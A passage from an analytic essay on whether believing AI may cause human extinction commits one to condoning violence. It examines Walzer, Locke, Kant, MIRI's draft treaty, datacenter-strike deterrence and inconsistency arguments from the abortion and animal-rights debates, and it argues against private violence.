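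Harming bystanders therefore needs the same kind of justification as diverting the trolley, which is that it does considerably more good than harm. Saving eight billion people would easily meet that standard, but only if the attack would actually save them. Bystanders also keep their rights, so they would have a claim to compensation even if the attack were justified, and some philosophers think they may also fight back.

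Many of the people an attacker claimed to be defending would object to the attack. Some philosophers think you need the consent of the people you defend, or at least that you mustn't defend them if they refuse. But their objection wouldn't by itself defeat the critic's argument. If a man is beating his five adult children and four refuse your help, you may still protect the fifth. One proposal is to ignore the benefits to people who refuse and ask whether the defense is still proportionate. If 99% of humanity refused, 80 million people would remain. Protecting that many would easily justify force against someone who was really about to kill them, though it would be misleading to call it humanity defending itself.

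These conditions show how violence could be wrong even if it worked. An attack might lower the risk of extinction and still wrong a developer who wasn't liable. It might also achieve something a lawful campaign would have achieved without hurting anyone, or kill a child asleep upstairs. Zvi can condemn all of these attacks without contradicting himself.

An exceptionless rule against violence is harder to defend when every condition for using force is met: a culpable person is about to kill everyone, nothing else would stop them, and force would harm no bystanders. Most people would permit force in that case. Zvi could reasonably answer that this would be ordinary self-defense, not political violence, and that nobody who has attacked an AI developer was in that situation.

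### Walzer's supreme emergency

The political theorist Michael Walzer is more permissive than most, because he sometimes allows the killing of people who aren't liable at all. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he used Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for a danger that is imminent and of an unusually horrifying kind. He argued that in such an emergency a political community may have to break even the rule against attacking civilians.

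Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. For a time, Britain had no major ally, a Nazi victory looked possible, and bombers were the only weapon that could reach Germany. Walzer thinks deliberately attacking civilians may have been justified then. But the bombing continued until 1945, long after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, and most of the civilians it killed died after the emergency had passed. So in Walzer's view, even the threat of Nazi rule could justify killing innocent people only while there was no other way to resist it.

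Extinction would be at least as horrifying as Nazi conquest. But Walzer confines supreme emergencies to political communities. He says individuals may attack their attackers but may not kill innocent people, even to save their own lives.

Walzer found this difference difficult to explain. He doubted that it was just a matter of how many lives a nation contains, because large nations would then have more license than small ones. In "Emergency Ethics," a 1988 lecture, he gave more weight to the idea that a community connects its living members with past and future generations, so destroying it is worse than killing the people alive at the time. He also argued that a person may choose to die instead of killing an innocent person, but a leader acts on behalf of others and has no right to make that choice for a whole people. Walzer thinks that leaders who break the rule are still guilty, even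 if they had to break it.

A critic could fairly say that extinction would destroy every community and every future generation, so Walzer's point about generations applies to it even more strongly. But his point about leaders counts against a private attacker. Nobody has asked the attacker to decide for everyone else whether there is an emergency, whether it is bad enough and whether anything else would work. Leaders can also get these questions wrong, but other people can argue with them beforehand and hold them to account afterward.

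Walzer's theory might permit a government to do terrible things to prevent extinction, which should worry people who expect an AI catastrophe as much as anyone else. But he requires milder measures to have failed first, and a treaty against superintelligence hasn't been tried, since no country has signed one.

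## Treaty enforcement by states and violence by individuals

Walzer allows leaders to do things in an emergency that he forbids private individuals to do. Many doomers draw a similar line. They condemn attacks like the one on Altman's home, but they want states to enforce a treaty against superintelligence, using military force if nothing else works. Critics reply that anyone who would accept an airstrike has already accepted violence.

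### The airstrike sentence

These critics usually have in mind a sentence from Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023). *TIME* published the article that March in response to an open letter, released a week earlier, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If intelligence showed that "a country outside the agreement" was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

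The sentence is advice to governments for a situation in which an international ban already exists. It isn't a call for readers to attack anything. In *Only law can prevent extinction*, Yudkowsky complains that opponents misquote him as calling for "bombing datacenters," or even for nuking them.

The claim that Yudkowsky proposed using nuclear weapons has some basis in the *TIME* article, which also said that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* was a typical hostile reaction. Yudkowsky replied that he had never proposed using nuclear weapons. He meant that the allies shouldn't back down if a country threatened nuclear retaliation for a conventional strike.

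Someone on Twitter asked Eliezer Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent advanced AI. He answered that enough should survive to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply. He later deleted the post because he worried that people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike, but he doesn't seem to have given up the view behind it, that a war with survivors is better than human extinction.

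That comparison is hard to dispute, but it doesn't determine how much risk of war a government should accept. Suppose a rogue datacenter adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, a strike would remove all of that added risk, and a nuclear war would kill five billion people. If we count only people alive today, the strike would save 80 million lives in expectation, and a 1.6% chance of starting the war would cancel that benefit. States therefore have to estimate what their violence would achieve, just as individuals do.

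### MIRI's draft treaty

Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since drafted a much more detailed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries would join later.

The draft works mainly by controlling chips. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Training a model with more than 10²² computing operations would require approval and monitoring, and training with more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. A hidden cluster of 16 chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Some models that existed in 2025 had already been trained with more, including China's DeepSeek-R1,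 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using those models under supervision.

Article XII, "Protective Actions," allows a member state to use force, including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware, if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. This applies whether or not the developer's country has joined the treaty. Except in emergencies, states must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any force must be necessary and proportionate, and it must stop when the threat ends. The state using force must publicly explain what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop.

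Under the draft treaty, private individuals can report violations, and member states must protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum. The treaty does not authorize individuals to attack anyone.

Countries may leave with twelve months' notice, but they must first hand over or disable their large chip clusters. They remain subject to Protective Actions afterward, so leaving the treaty wouldn't free them from the ban.

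No government has adopted any of this. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues repeated that the political will doesn't yet exist.

### Taxes, gangs and guns

Yudkowsky accepts that law rests on force. *Only law can prevent extinction* opens with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's observation that anyone who keeps refusing to pay taxes, and then resists jail, will eventually get shot. But taxpayers know they can avoid this by paying. Yudkowsky argues that force in a well-run state is predictable, comes from a few known sources, and can be avoided by following the rules. Laws can still be terribly unjust, but people are better off if they can at least stay safe by obeying them.

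Altman could stay safe under a ban on superintelligence by not building it. He had no such option when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his gate, because no public rule set out how he could avoid the attack. Giving in to one attacker also wouldn't protect him from the next, who might want something else.

In a 1919 lecture, the sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. This definition helps explain why private violence frightens people who aren't its targets, though it doesn't make a state's violence right. If individuals may use force whenever they think the stakes are high enough, there is no obvious limit to how many people others have to fear.

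Force isn't lawful just because it's predictable. Suppose a gang announces that it will burn down any building with more than 16 AI chips in it. People could predict the violence and avoid it by getting rid of their chips, but it would still be unlawful. The gang wrote the rule by itself and decides who has broken it, and nobody can appeal its decisions or vote it out.

John Locke thought this was a major reason for having governments. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that without a government everyone has the right to punish wrongs, but people are biased judges in their own cases, so they need a common judge. Yudkowsky's distinction is much stronger with this addition, because it then depends on who has the authority to make and apply the rules as well as on whether people can follow them.

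A treaty between states could also restrict all AI developers at once, whereas private violence against one leaves others free to continue the work elsewhere. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those processors. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies joined, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. So someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely can consistently believe that attacking a developer would achieve nothing and that an enforced treaty would work.

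Accepting that states may use force to enforce a treaty doesn't commit anyone to accepting violence by individuals. People who want burglars sent to prison don't have to condone a homeowner who keeps a burglar locked in the basement for a year.

### Shapira's tree of possibilities

Shapira told Alioto that a policy is like a tree of possibilities. In the scenario he considers most realistic, the major AI powers sign a treaty, nobody dares to build a forbidden datacenter, and everything stays peaceful. On one unfortunate branch, somebody defies the treaty and ignores every warning, and an airstrike follows. Shapira thinks it is misleading to describe the whole policy as a call for violence because of that branch, since every enforced law has a similar one.

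He gave the example of a guard who shoots a person who is on the way to plant a bomb in the Hoover Dam. Someone who supports armed guards at the dam isn't calling for a shooting, and would be delighted if the guards never fired.

Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter in 2023 that he saw little moral difference between using force and threatening it without ever having to use it. He was defending his choice to be blunt, arguing that people who propose laws should be honest about the harm that enforcing them could cause.

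The two positions are compatible. Shapira is right that supporting a threat doesn't mean wanting anyone to carry it out. But if bombing the datacenter would be wrong, saying that it probably won't happen is a weak defense, so people who support the treaty have to be prepared to defend the strike itself.

### Alioto's objections

Alioto objected to the airstrike sentence for four reasons. It made no exception for countries that hadn't signed the treaty, even allies. If France stayed out, he said, the policy would allow an airstrike on Paris over a datacenter that might only be streaming video games. It made no exception for civilians, although people work in datacenters and a government could build one under its capital. It didn't account for the consequences of bombing a datacenter beneath the Kremlin, for example. Finally, he said he drew the line at unilateral action, and the sentence let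 one ally attack on its own intelligence without the others' agreement.

Shapira had described airstrikes on countries that broke a treaty adopted by a democratic international vote. Alioto replied that Yudkowsky hadn't written that. Alioto was right, because Yudkowsky's sentence is explicitly about a country outside the agreement. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had made the same point about the article, saying it went considerably beyond a treaty "with teeth."

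Shapira partly conceded the point. He said that if only the United States and China made a treaty and then bombed France or Russia for ignoring it, that would be "an internationally lawless thing to do" and arguably excessively violent.

MIRI's draft answers some of these objections. A datacenter that only streamed games wouldn't qualify as a target, because a state needs credible evidence of work toward superintelligence before it attacks. States must also try to limit harm to civilians, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements," which gives them wide discretion.

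On the other points, the draft confirms what Alioto feared. It gives no exemption to allies or to countries that never joined. Alioto objected to this, though it makes sense if a superintelligence would be equally deadly wherever it was built. The draft also allows a single member state to act alone, with an Executive Council reviewing the action afterward. According to MIRI's 2026 summary of the draft, the council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by unanimous consensus. Either country could presumably block a finding against its own airstrike.

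Alioto's last objection was to the word "airstrike." He would have had no complaint if Yudkowsky had written "sufficient enforcement" instead. Shapira asked whether he would then have pictured an airstrike as the worst case. Alioto said he would have pictured a broad coalition choosing among many options, from a phone call to military intervention. "I never said there should never be military intervention," he added.

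So the two men disagreed much less about policy than it had seemed. Alioto also stretched "violent rhetoric" to cover a policy he considered justified, shooting intruders who threaten critical infrastructure. By that standard, many ordinary security policies involve violent rhetoric, so the term can't show that doomers in particular have accepted anything unusual. He said several times that the article wasn't a call for vigilante violence.

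His worry that some readers would misunderstand the word "airstrike" is reasonable, and the *TIME* sentence omits the milder measures a government would try first. But vague wording has drawbacks too. Shapira said Yudkowsky was trying to prevent a treaty whose only penalty was a fine. A country might willingly pay a billion dollars a year for the chance to build superintelligence.

If North Korea built a forbidden datacenter, Yudkowsky would want the great powers to tell it plainly that they would destroy the datacenter unless North Korea shut it down. His reason is that wars often start because one side doesn't realize what the other will fight over. He cites a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for weakness.

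Alioto suggested that Yudkowsky should save such language for private talks with presidents. That might be good advice for a magazine writer, but the policy would have to be public, because people can't predict and avoid force unless someone has told them what will trigger it.

### Lawless states and legitimate rebels

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay agreed that predictable punishment under known rules is better than vigilantism, but denied that states always punish predictably and that private groups always act as vigilantes. Some states punish people capriciously and destroy the institutions that might hold them to account. The commenter argued that the English Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the 1640s was legitimate because it was defending rules that the king had broken. Another reader made a similar argument about the American revolutionaries, who claimed rights that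 English law already recognized.

Yudkowsky mostly agrees. He doesn't think force is always right when it is lawful or always wrong when it is unlawful. He limits his description of lawful force to "a high-functioning ideal state," and has said elsewhere that one can make a case for John Brown, who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave uprising.

Immanuel Kant argued that people never have a right to rebel, because overthrowing their ruler by force destroys the only common judge they have. John Locke thought that a ruler who betrays the people's trust has already destroyed that common judge, and that the people may resist if no judge on earth can settle the dispute.

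A critic could use Locke to defend violence against AI developers. Locke thought governments exist to protect people's lives, liberty and property. If a government lets companies risk everyone's lives, perhaps it has betrayed its people's trust.

But Locke expected people to put up with serious mistakes, and to rise only after "a long train of abuses," not over one bad policy. Doomers in a democracy also still have lawful ways to oppose AI. And one person with a Molotov cocktail has little in common with Parliament or the Continental Congress, which were assemblies that debated, published their reasons and answered to at least some of the people they claimed to represent.

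The reply would be weaker under a worse government. If a regime canceled elections, jailed its critics and built superintelligence itself, doomers living under it couldn't reject violence just by pointing to the law. They would have to rely on the moral and practical objections.

### Strikes on countries that never signed

The treaty's supporters have more trouble showing legal authority when the target is another country. The state monopoly on force that Weber described ends at the border, and no world government exists to authorize an airstrike beyond it. Locke wrote that the rulers of independent countries are in a state of nature toward one another, meaning that they have no common judge. Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that one state can't wage war to punish another, because punishment requires a superior and neither state is the other's superior.

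The closest thing to a common judge is the UN Security Council, which can authorize force to protect international peace. But each of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) has a veto, so the Council could never authorize a strike on one of them without that member's consent.

MIRI's draft treaty relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that self-defense against superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. This reading is controversial because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers who accept that a state may strike first do so only when an attack is imminent. Training an AI model isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense, even if it might kill everyone.

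Kant gives the draft some support. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he accepted that a state with no shared law to appeal to may act first against a neighbor whose power is growing dangerously. But he was describing the lawless condition he wanted states to escape.

Yudkowsky admits that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten a country that hadn't signed its treaty, but he thinks a plan that needed every country's consent would be impossible. As a precedent, he cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He thinks that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

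The Security Council unanimously condemned the airstrike on Osirak as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that the strike also backfired, because it pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and much more determined weapons program. If she is right, the precedent shows that state violence can increase the danger it is meant to remove.

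A strike on a country that never signed the treaty would be lawful only in a limited sense. The states would act under public rules that others could know and obey, but the target wouldn't have accepted those rules, and no shared authority would have imposed them. In this respect, the strike would resemble private violence more than Shapira's account of an enforced treaty suggests. It would still differ from a firebombing, because the target would get a public warning and a chance to comply, and the states could also shut down rival projects.

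The reasoning behind such strikes also applies to a supporter's own country. If China and Russia signed a treaty and the United States refused, it would allow an attack on an American datacenter. When someone raised this case in 2023, one American who shared Yudkowsky's fears said they would accept the strike, even if it killed many people. Anyone who would bomb only foreign datacenters supports a different policy, which uses the ban as a weapon against rivals.

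People who think an AI catastrophe is likely don't have to support strikes on countries outside the treaty. They could support military force only against countries that signed, or only in cases that the Security Council approves, and accept the gap in enforcement this would leave. Both positions are consistent with condemning the attack on Altman's home.

### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of an AI treaty often compare it to the control of nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons by the 1970s; nine have them today. Yudkowsky points out that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could stop nuclear weapons from spreading everywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but cooperated on the problem because both expected to suffer in a nuclear war. People who feared that war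 did not have to attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they were sincere.

The main agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear facilities. MIRI's draft borrows heavily from this system, including its use of cameras and seals.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence that rival powers can restrain a dangerous technology for decades, but its enforcement has been less successful. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has survived these failures so far, but Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't survive a single failure of an AI ban.

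MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) acknowledges another difference. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep the weapons they already had, while a ban on superintelligence would bind the great powers too. MIRI prefers to compare its plan to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Hitler. That comparison helps explain why rivals might cooperate, but it fits less well with presenting enforcement as ordinary law, because wartime allies fight an enemy whether or not it has accepted their rules.

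Some experts doubt that any treaty on this model would work. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI as capable as humans. Its alternatives include an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

### Deterrence without a treaty

States might attack each other's datacenters even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang.

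*Superintelligence Strategy*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, explains the reasoning behind mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that builds superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it keeps control of it, and would endanger every country if it loses control. Its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and the threat of sabotage might be enough to stop it. The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate.

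The sabotage could begin with spying and hacking. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that it might escalate to physical strikes on datacenters and the power plants that supply them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large datacenters far from cities so that such strikes would kill fewer people, which partly answers Alioto's objection about civilians.

One reply, *Superintelligence Strategy: A Pragmatic Path to Doom*, objects that *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts what sounds like a "Hot War" as the default, yet dismisses a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan." The objection has some force, since both strategies may end in airstrikes but only the moratorium starts with an agreement. However, Hendrycks and colleagues are partly predicting what states will do. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat that no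 superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, sabotage will happen either way, and states can choose only whether to plan for it.

MIRI mainly objects that deterrence works only on people who are afraid. Some governments and companies may be so sure that superintelligence would bring them unlimited wealth and power that no threat would stop them from trying to build it. MIRI therefore wants to make building superintelligence impossible, rather than merely threaten those who try.

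MAIM is also further from lawful force than the treaty, under which countries would follow the same limits on chips and training and a council would review each strike. Under MAIM, each state decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable. Clear public warnings would make the sabotage more predictable, but they wouldn't give anyone the authority to carry it out.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is also a problem for critics who think that accepting airstrikes means accepting violence in general. Its argument doesn't require a high P(doom), because a state would have a reason to sabotage a rival's AI project even if the rival was certain to keep its AI under control. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-wrote the paper. If contemplating strikes on datacenters committed a person to condoning the firebombing of an executive's home, it would commit Schmidt too,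 whatever he thinks the chances of extinction are.

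## Whether refusing to condone violence shows insincerity or a false belief

Nearly all prominent doomers condemn violence by individuals, and some critics hold this against them. These critics run the condoning argument backwards. If a high P(doom) commits a person to condoning violence, and doomers don't condone it, then something must be wrong with the doomers or with their belief. People have drawn three different conclusions from this:

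- Doomers don't really believe that AI will probably kill everyone.
- Doomers condemn violence only because it would fail, so their condemnation is just strategy.
- The belief would justify violence, so it must be false, or at least nobody should voice it.

Together, these conclusions leave doomers without an acceptable answer. In the trap Zvi describes, a doomer who supports violence is considered horrible and must be stopped, while one who opposes it can be ignored.

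### The charge of insincerity

After the attack on Altman's home, one poster on X told doomers to have the courage of their convictions or shut up. Another wrote that if they believed what they said and still refused to be violent, they were cowards, and also that they "believe in nothing." These two accusations conflict, because a coward believes he ought to do something and is too frightened to do it. Calling doomers cowards therefore concedes that they are sincere.

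The charge came back in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that this was "not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a nearly identical post by a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, and warns that the attention isn't evidence that Coxon was more credible.

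Many readers didn't believe him. According to Goedecke, some suspected a campaign for regulation or an attempt to raise share prices. Others thought nobody could really hold such a belief, because anyone who did would be bombing datacenters instead of posting online. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups helped spread the idea that AI warnings are a "psyop". That may be true, but we learn from it only about the motives of the people spreading the idea.

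A stronger version of the charge starts from the fact that we often judge what people believe by what they do. If a man says the ice is thin and then walks across it, he probably doesn't think it's thin. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain even defined belief by readiness to act.

What people do depends on several beliefs and aims. If a woman says it will rain and leaves home without an umbrella, she may not believe her own forecast, but it may also be that her umbrella is broken or that the only one in the house belongs to a neighbor. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely and rejects violence may likewise think that violence wouldn't work, or that it would be wrong even if it did.

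The refusal therefore shows, at most, that doomers reject one of the argument's five premises. The critic assumes it is premise 1, that doom is probable. Doomers are much more likely to reject premise 3, that violence would reduce the risk, or premise 4, that a rational person condones whatever has the best expected outcome, since many of them have publicly argued against these premises.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a particular doomer is sincere, and that an insincere one would condemn violence 99% of the time. Hearing the doomer condemn violence should lower your estimate only to 49% if a sincere one would do so 95% of the time, but to 9% if a sincere one would do so 10% of the time. The critic needs something like the 10% figure, and can't defend it without premises 3 and 4.

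The condoning argument could show at most that doomers should approve of violence, so it also can't support the posters who ask why doomers don't bomb datacenters. A person could approve of violence and still leave it to others out of fear.

### The same charge against abortion opponents

In May 2009, a gunman murdered George Tiller, a Kansas doctor who performed late abortions. The main anti-abortion groups denounced the murder. William Saletan argued in Slate that this showed they didn't literally think abortion was murder. He wrote that if a doctor were butchering hundreds of old or disabled people and the authorities failed to stop him, somebody would use force.

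Saletan argued more carefully than the people who taunt doomers. He granted that other providers usually replace a murdered doctor, but claimed that some of Tiller's patients had nowhere else to go. He also offered evidence unrelated to violence, challenging readers to find a single bill from these groups that treated a woman who had an abortion as a murderer. He said they didn't even propose jailing her.

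This second test is fairer than the first because it concerns what people want the law to do rather than whether they would break it. Doomers do well on it. MIRI's draft treaty, which provides for military strikes, is the kind of drastic law one would expect from people who thought everyone might die. Critics who cite the airstrike sentence as proof that doomers are extreme can't easily also claim that doomers don't act as if they believe what they say.

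A 2009 discussion at Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, included a version of the charge that is closer to Haider's complaint because it is about attitudes. On this version, a non-pacifist who literally believes that abortion is murder may think Tiller's killing was imprudent, and may even regret it deeply, but can't be horrified by it as wrong in itself.

This overlooks people who accept force by police and armies but not by private individuals. Robert P. George, a Princeton law professor who opposes abortion, called the killing "a gravely wicked thing," as The Week's *George Tiller* reports, and he could say so without being a pacifist. The American Spectator's *Murder Still Isn't Pro-Life* gives a different answer, to a reader who asked about shooting a deranged killer in a neighbor's house. The writer hoped to be able to disable such a killer, but pointed out that in abortion the neighbor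 has invited the killer in and may find another one. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about replaceability.

Philosophers have examined a wider range of these charges, mostly about miscarriage and frozen embryos. Critics ask why people who think embryos are persons do so little to prevent miscarriages or to adopt embryos left over from fertility treatment. Colgrove, Blackshaw and Rodger call these "inconsistency arguments" in *Prolife Hypocrisy*. In each one, the critic says what opponents of abortion would do if they were consistent, asserts that they don't do it, and concludes that they are inconsistent.

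The paper finds four common problems, and all four affect the charge against doomers:

- The people accused differ in what they believe.
- A belief that seems to require some act may not require it once we consider the person's other beliefs.
- There are many ways to act on a belief.
- Showing that people are inconsistent doesn't show that their belief is false.

Colgrove and colleagues add that such an argument would hardly matter even if it succeeded. At best, they think, it would either encourage millions of people to make the world much worse by the critic's own standards or promote irresponsible habits of thought and conduct. The first possibility is especially worrying here, because a doomer who became convinced of the inconsistency could remove it by starting to condone violence.

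Simkulet (2021), in *The Moral Significance of Abortion Inconsistency Arguments*, replies that the paper's objections fail and threaten to undermine ethical inquiry. His reply has some merit, because if "they have other beliefs" were always a good enough answer, nobody could ever show that anyone was inconsistent. Another critic, Joshua Shaw, complained that Blackshaw, Colgrove and Rodger had misrepresented the arguments. They rejected most of his criticism but agreed, in *Why inconsistency arguments fail* (2022), that each argument needs its own examination.

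*Abortion Ban Advocates and Rape Exception* defends a more precise way to argue from inconsistency, which is to derive an awkward result from premises that Blackshaw himself had stated. That seems to be the right standard. If a particular doomer has publicly accepted all five premises of the condoning argument, a critic can fairly say that this person should condone violence. But the critic can't extend this conclusion to doomers in general by supplying premises they haven't accepted.

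### Condemning violence because it would fail

Suppose a boss asks an employee why he doesn't steal from the office safe, and he answers that it has an alarm. He hasn't said he would steal if the alarm were off, but his boss will probably wonder. People tend to give the reason that matters most to them, so a doomer who says only that violence wouldn't work invites the suspicion that he would condone it if it did.

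Giving one reason against violence doesn't mean denying the others, though it's reasonable to be suspicious of an argument based on effectiveness. Speakers choose reasons to suit their listeners. Someone trying to talk a burglar out of robbing a safe would be wise to mention the alarm. Yudkowsky likewise argued that violence would be ineffective to reach readers whom moral arguments wouldn't convince.

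Zvi describes critics who aren't satisfied when a doomer says that violence is immoral and wouldn't work. They object that the doomer never said they would still condemn it if it did work. Zvi compares this objection to asking a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and getting angry at having to ask.

A "strategic" objection to violence can be that it would make a movement look bad, or that it would make the people the movement wants to protect less safe. Refusing to condone violence for the second reason doesn't show insincerity, just as a doctor who withholds a drug because it would kill the patient isn't faking concern.

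Some defenders of animal rights accept much of what critics say to insult them. Müller and Spang, in *If animals have rights, why not bomb slaughterhouses?*, start from the roughly ten billion land animals killed in American slaughterhouses in 2022. They find pacifism unsatisfying because it allows far greater violence against animals to continue. They think activists should reject violence mainly because it backfires. Attacks and threats against an animal testing company in the 1990s and early 2000s led Scotland Yard to create a new department to monitor activists, and an American law made some of this activism punishable as terrorism.

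On this view, an activist may be someone who would be a militant if not for other moral reasons. Müller and Spang call this "conflicted non-violence." Such a person can sincerely condemn an attack, although the condemnation depends on the evidence about whether violence backfires.

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published after the attack on Altman's home, targets this weakness. It accepts that the groups' disavowals seem sincere, but argues that they don't resolve a "logical trap." It claims that no prominent doomer has answered the question "what then?" if coalition building fails, democracy proves too slow and the companies keep going.

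Zvi allows no exceptions, so he has already answered this question. It is a good question for a doomer who relies only on outcomes, though. Violence could still be useless after every lawful campaign had failed. But much of the case against violence is that it would damage lawful campaigning, which no longer matters once campaigning has no chance. The doomer could still point to replaceability and to the danger that frightened companies would speed up, but the case would be weaker than it is now. Anyone who wants to condemn violence as confidently in that situation also needs a rule or a moral constraint.

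Müller and Spang offer a partial answer for activists who judge violence by its outcomes. Violence might succeed if a movement had an army large enough to lay siege to the whole meat industry and enough influence to prevent a legislative reaction. But a movement that powerful could have won peacefully, so its violence would be gratuitous. The same seems roughly true of AI, since a group too weak to obtain a treaty is probably also too weak to stop every developer by force. The argument isn't conclusive, because a group could have the means to destroy something without being able to persuade a legislature.

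### Beliefs that seem to justify violence

Zvi quotes a post whose writer says that people who promote the idea of AI ending humanity are contributing to attacks, and that "It has to stop." The writer gives no argument about whether the idea is true. Another poster summed up the position this way: either a new technology can't possibly threaten humanity's existence, or if one does, you aren't allowed to say so.

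Philosophers have a more respectable argument of this form, called the militancy objection to animal rights. If pigs and cows have rights like ours, it seems permissible to kill farmers to protect the animals. Proponents of the objection find that absurd and conclude that animals must not have such rights.

It is fair to judge a *moral* claim partly by what it implies. If a principle implies that we may murder someone, we have good reason to doubt it. Sanchez (2009), in *Will Saletan's Moderation*, was horrified that Slate had even asked whether it was wrong to murder an abortion provider, because sane people don't regard the question as open.

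P(doom) is an estimate of how likely catastrophe is, not a moral claim, and disliking what an estimate would justify doesn't make it wrong. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, and someone argues that this would justify robbing banks to pay for a rocket. We would look for a mistake in the argument for robbing banks rather than in the astronomers' measurements.

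Premise 4 of the condoning argument is a moral claim. If the argument's conclusion is absurd, we should give up that premise before we change our estimate of the risk. Many doomers already reject premise 4, so the absurdity of the conclusion supports their view.

Philosophers who defend animal rights disagree about whether violence to protect animals is justified. Hereth (2021), in *Animal Rights Pacifism*, argues for pacifism, partly because a mistaken militant wrongly kills someone, which is harder to justify than wrongly letting someone die, as a mistaken pacifist does. The pseudonymous Hardman (2021), in *In Defense of Direct Action*, defends violent coercion to protect animals, while admitting that this stance has little direct support among philosophers of animal ethics. Müller and Spang, who also take animal rights seriously, give a third answer, so believing in those rights doesn't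 settle a person's attitude to violence.

### How far the parallels go

The charges have the same structure in all three debates, but the beliefs behind them differ.

| | Abortion | Animal slaughter | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What believers object to | Killings that happen every day | Killings that happen every day | A catastrophe that may never happen |
| What people mainly dispute | Whether a fetus has a right to life | Whether animals have rights | What AI will do |
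| What partial success achieves | Some fetuses survive | Some animals survive | Little, if others build it anyway |

The last row makes the insincerity charge harder to sustain against doomers. An opponent of abortion who thought an attack would prevent even one abortion would have to explain why that didn't justify the attack, but a doomer who thinks an attack would leave everyone in as much danger as before doesn't have to explain this. The first row also weakens the charge, since the developers may never kill anyone.

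The charge is stronger against doomers in other respects. Everyone agrees that it would be terrible for all humans to die, so doomers can't appeal to reasonable disagreement about whether the victims matter. The victims would also include the doomers' own children.

All three groups can distinguish killing from failing to prevent deaths. *The Scourges* uses this distinction to explain why opponents of abortion put more effort into stopping abortions than miscarriages. It argues that the wrongness of killing is largely unrelated to consequences, so this priority doesn't show that opponents of abortion secretly doubt an embryo's right to life. By the same reasoning, a doomer can refuse to kill a developer while still believing that AI will kill everyone.

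### Voicing a dangerous belief

A belief can be true and still be dangerous to state carelessly, so it's fair to question how doomers express theirs, as Abrams does in asking for less apocalyptic language. Journalists face a similar problem when they report suicides, because some reporting seems to lead to more of them. Guidelines ask journalists to leave out the method and tell readers where to find help, but still allow them to report the death. Similarly, a doomer can say how likely a catastrophe is while explaining what people can lawfully do about it and why violence is wrong.

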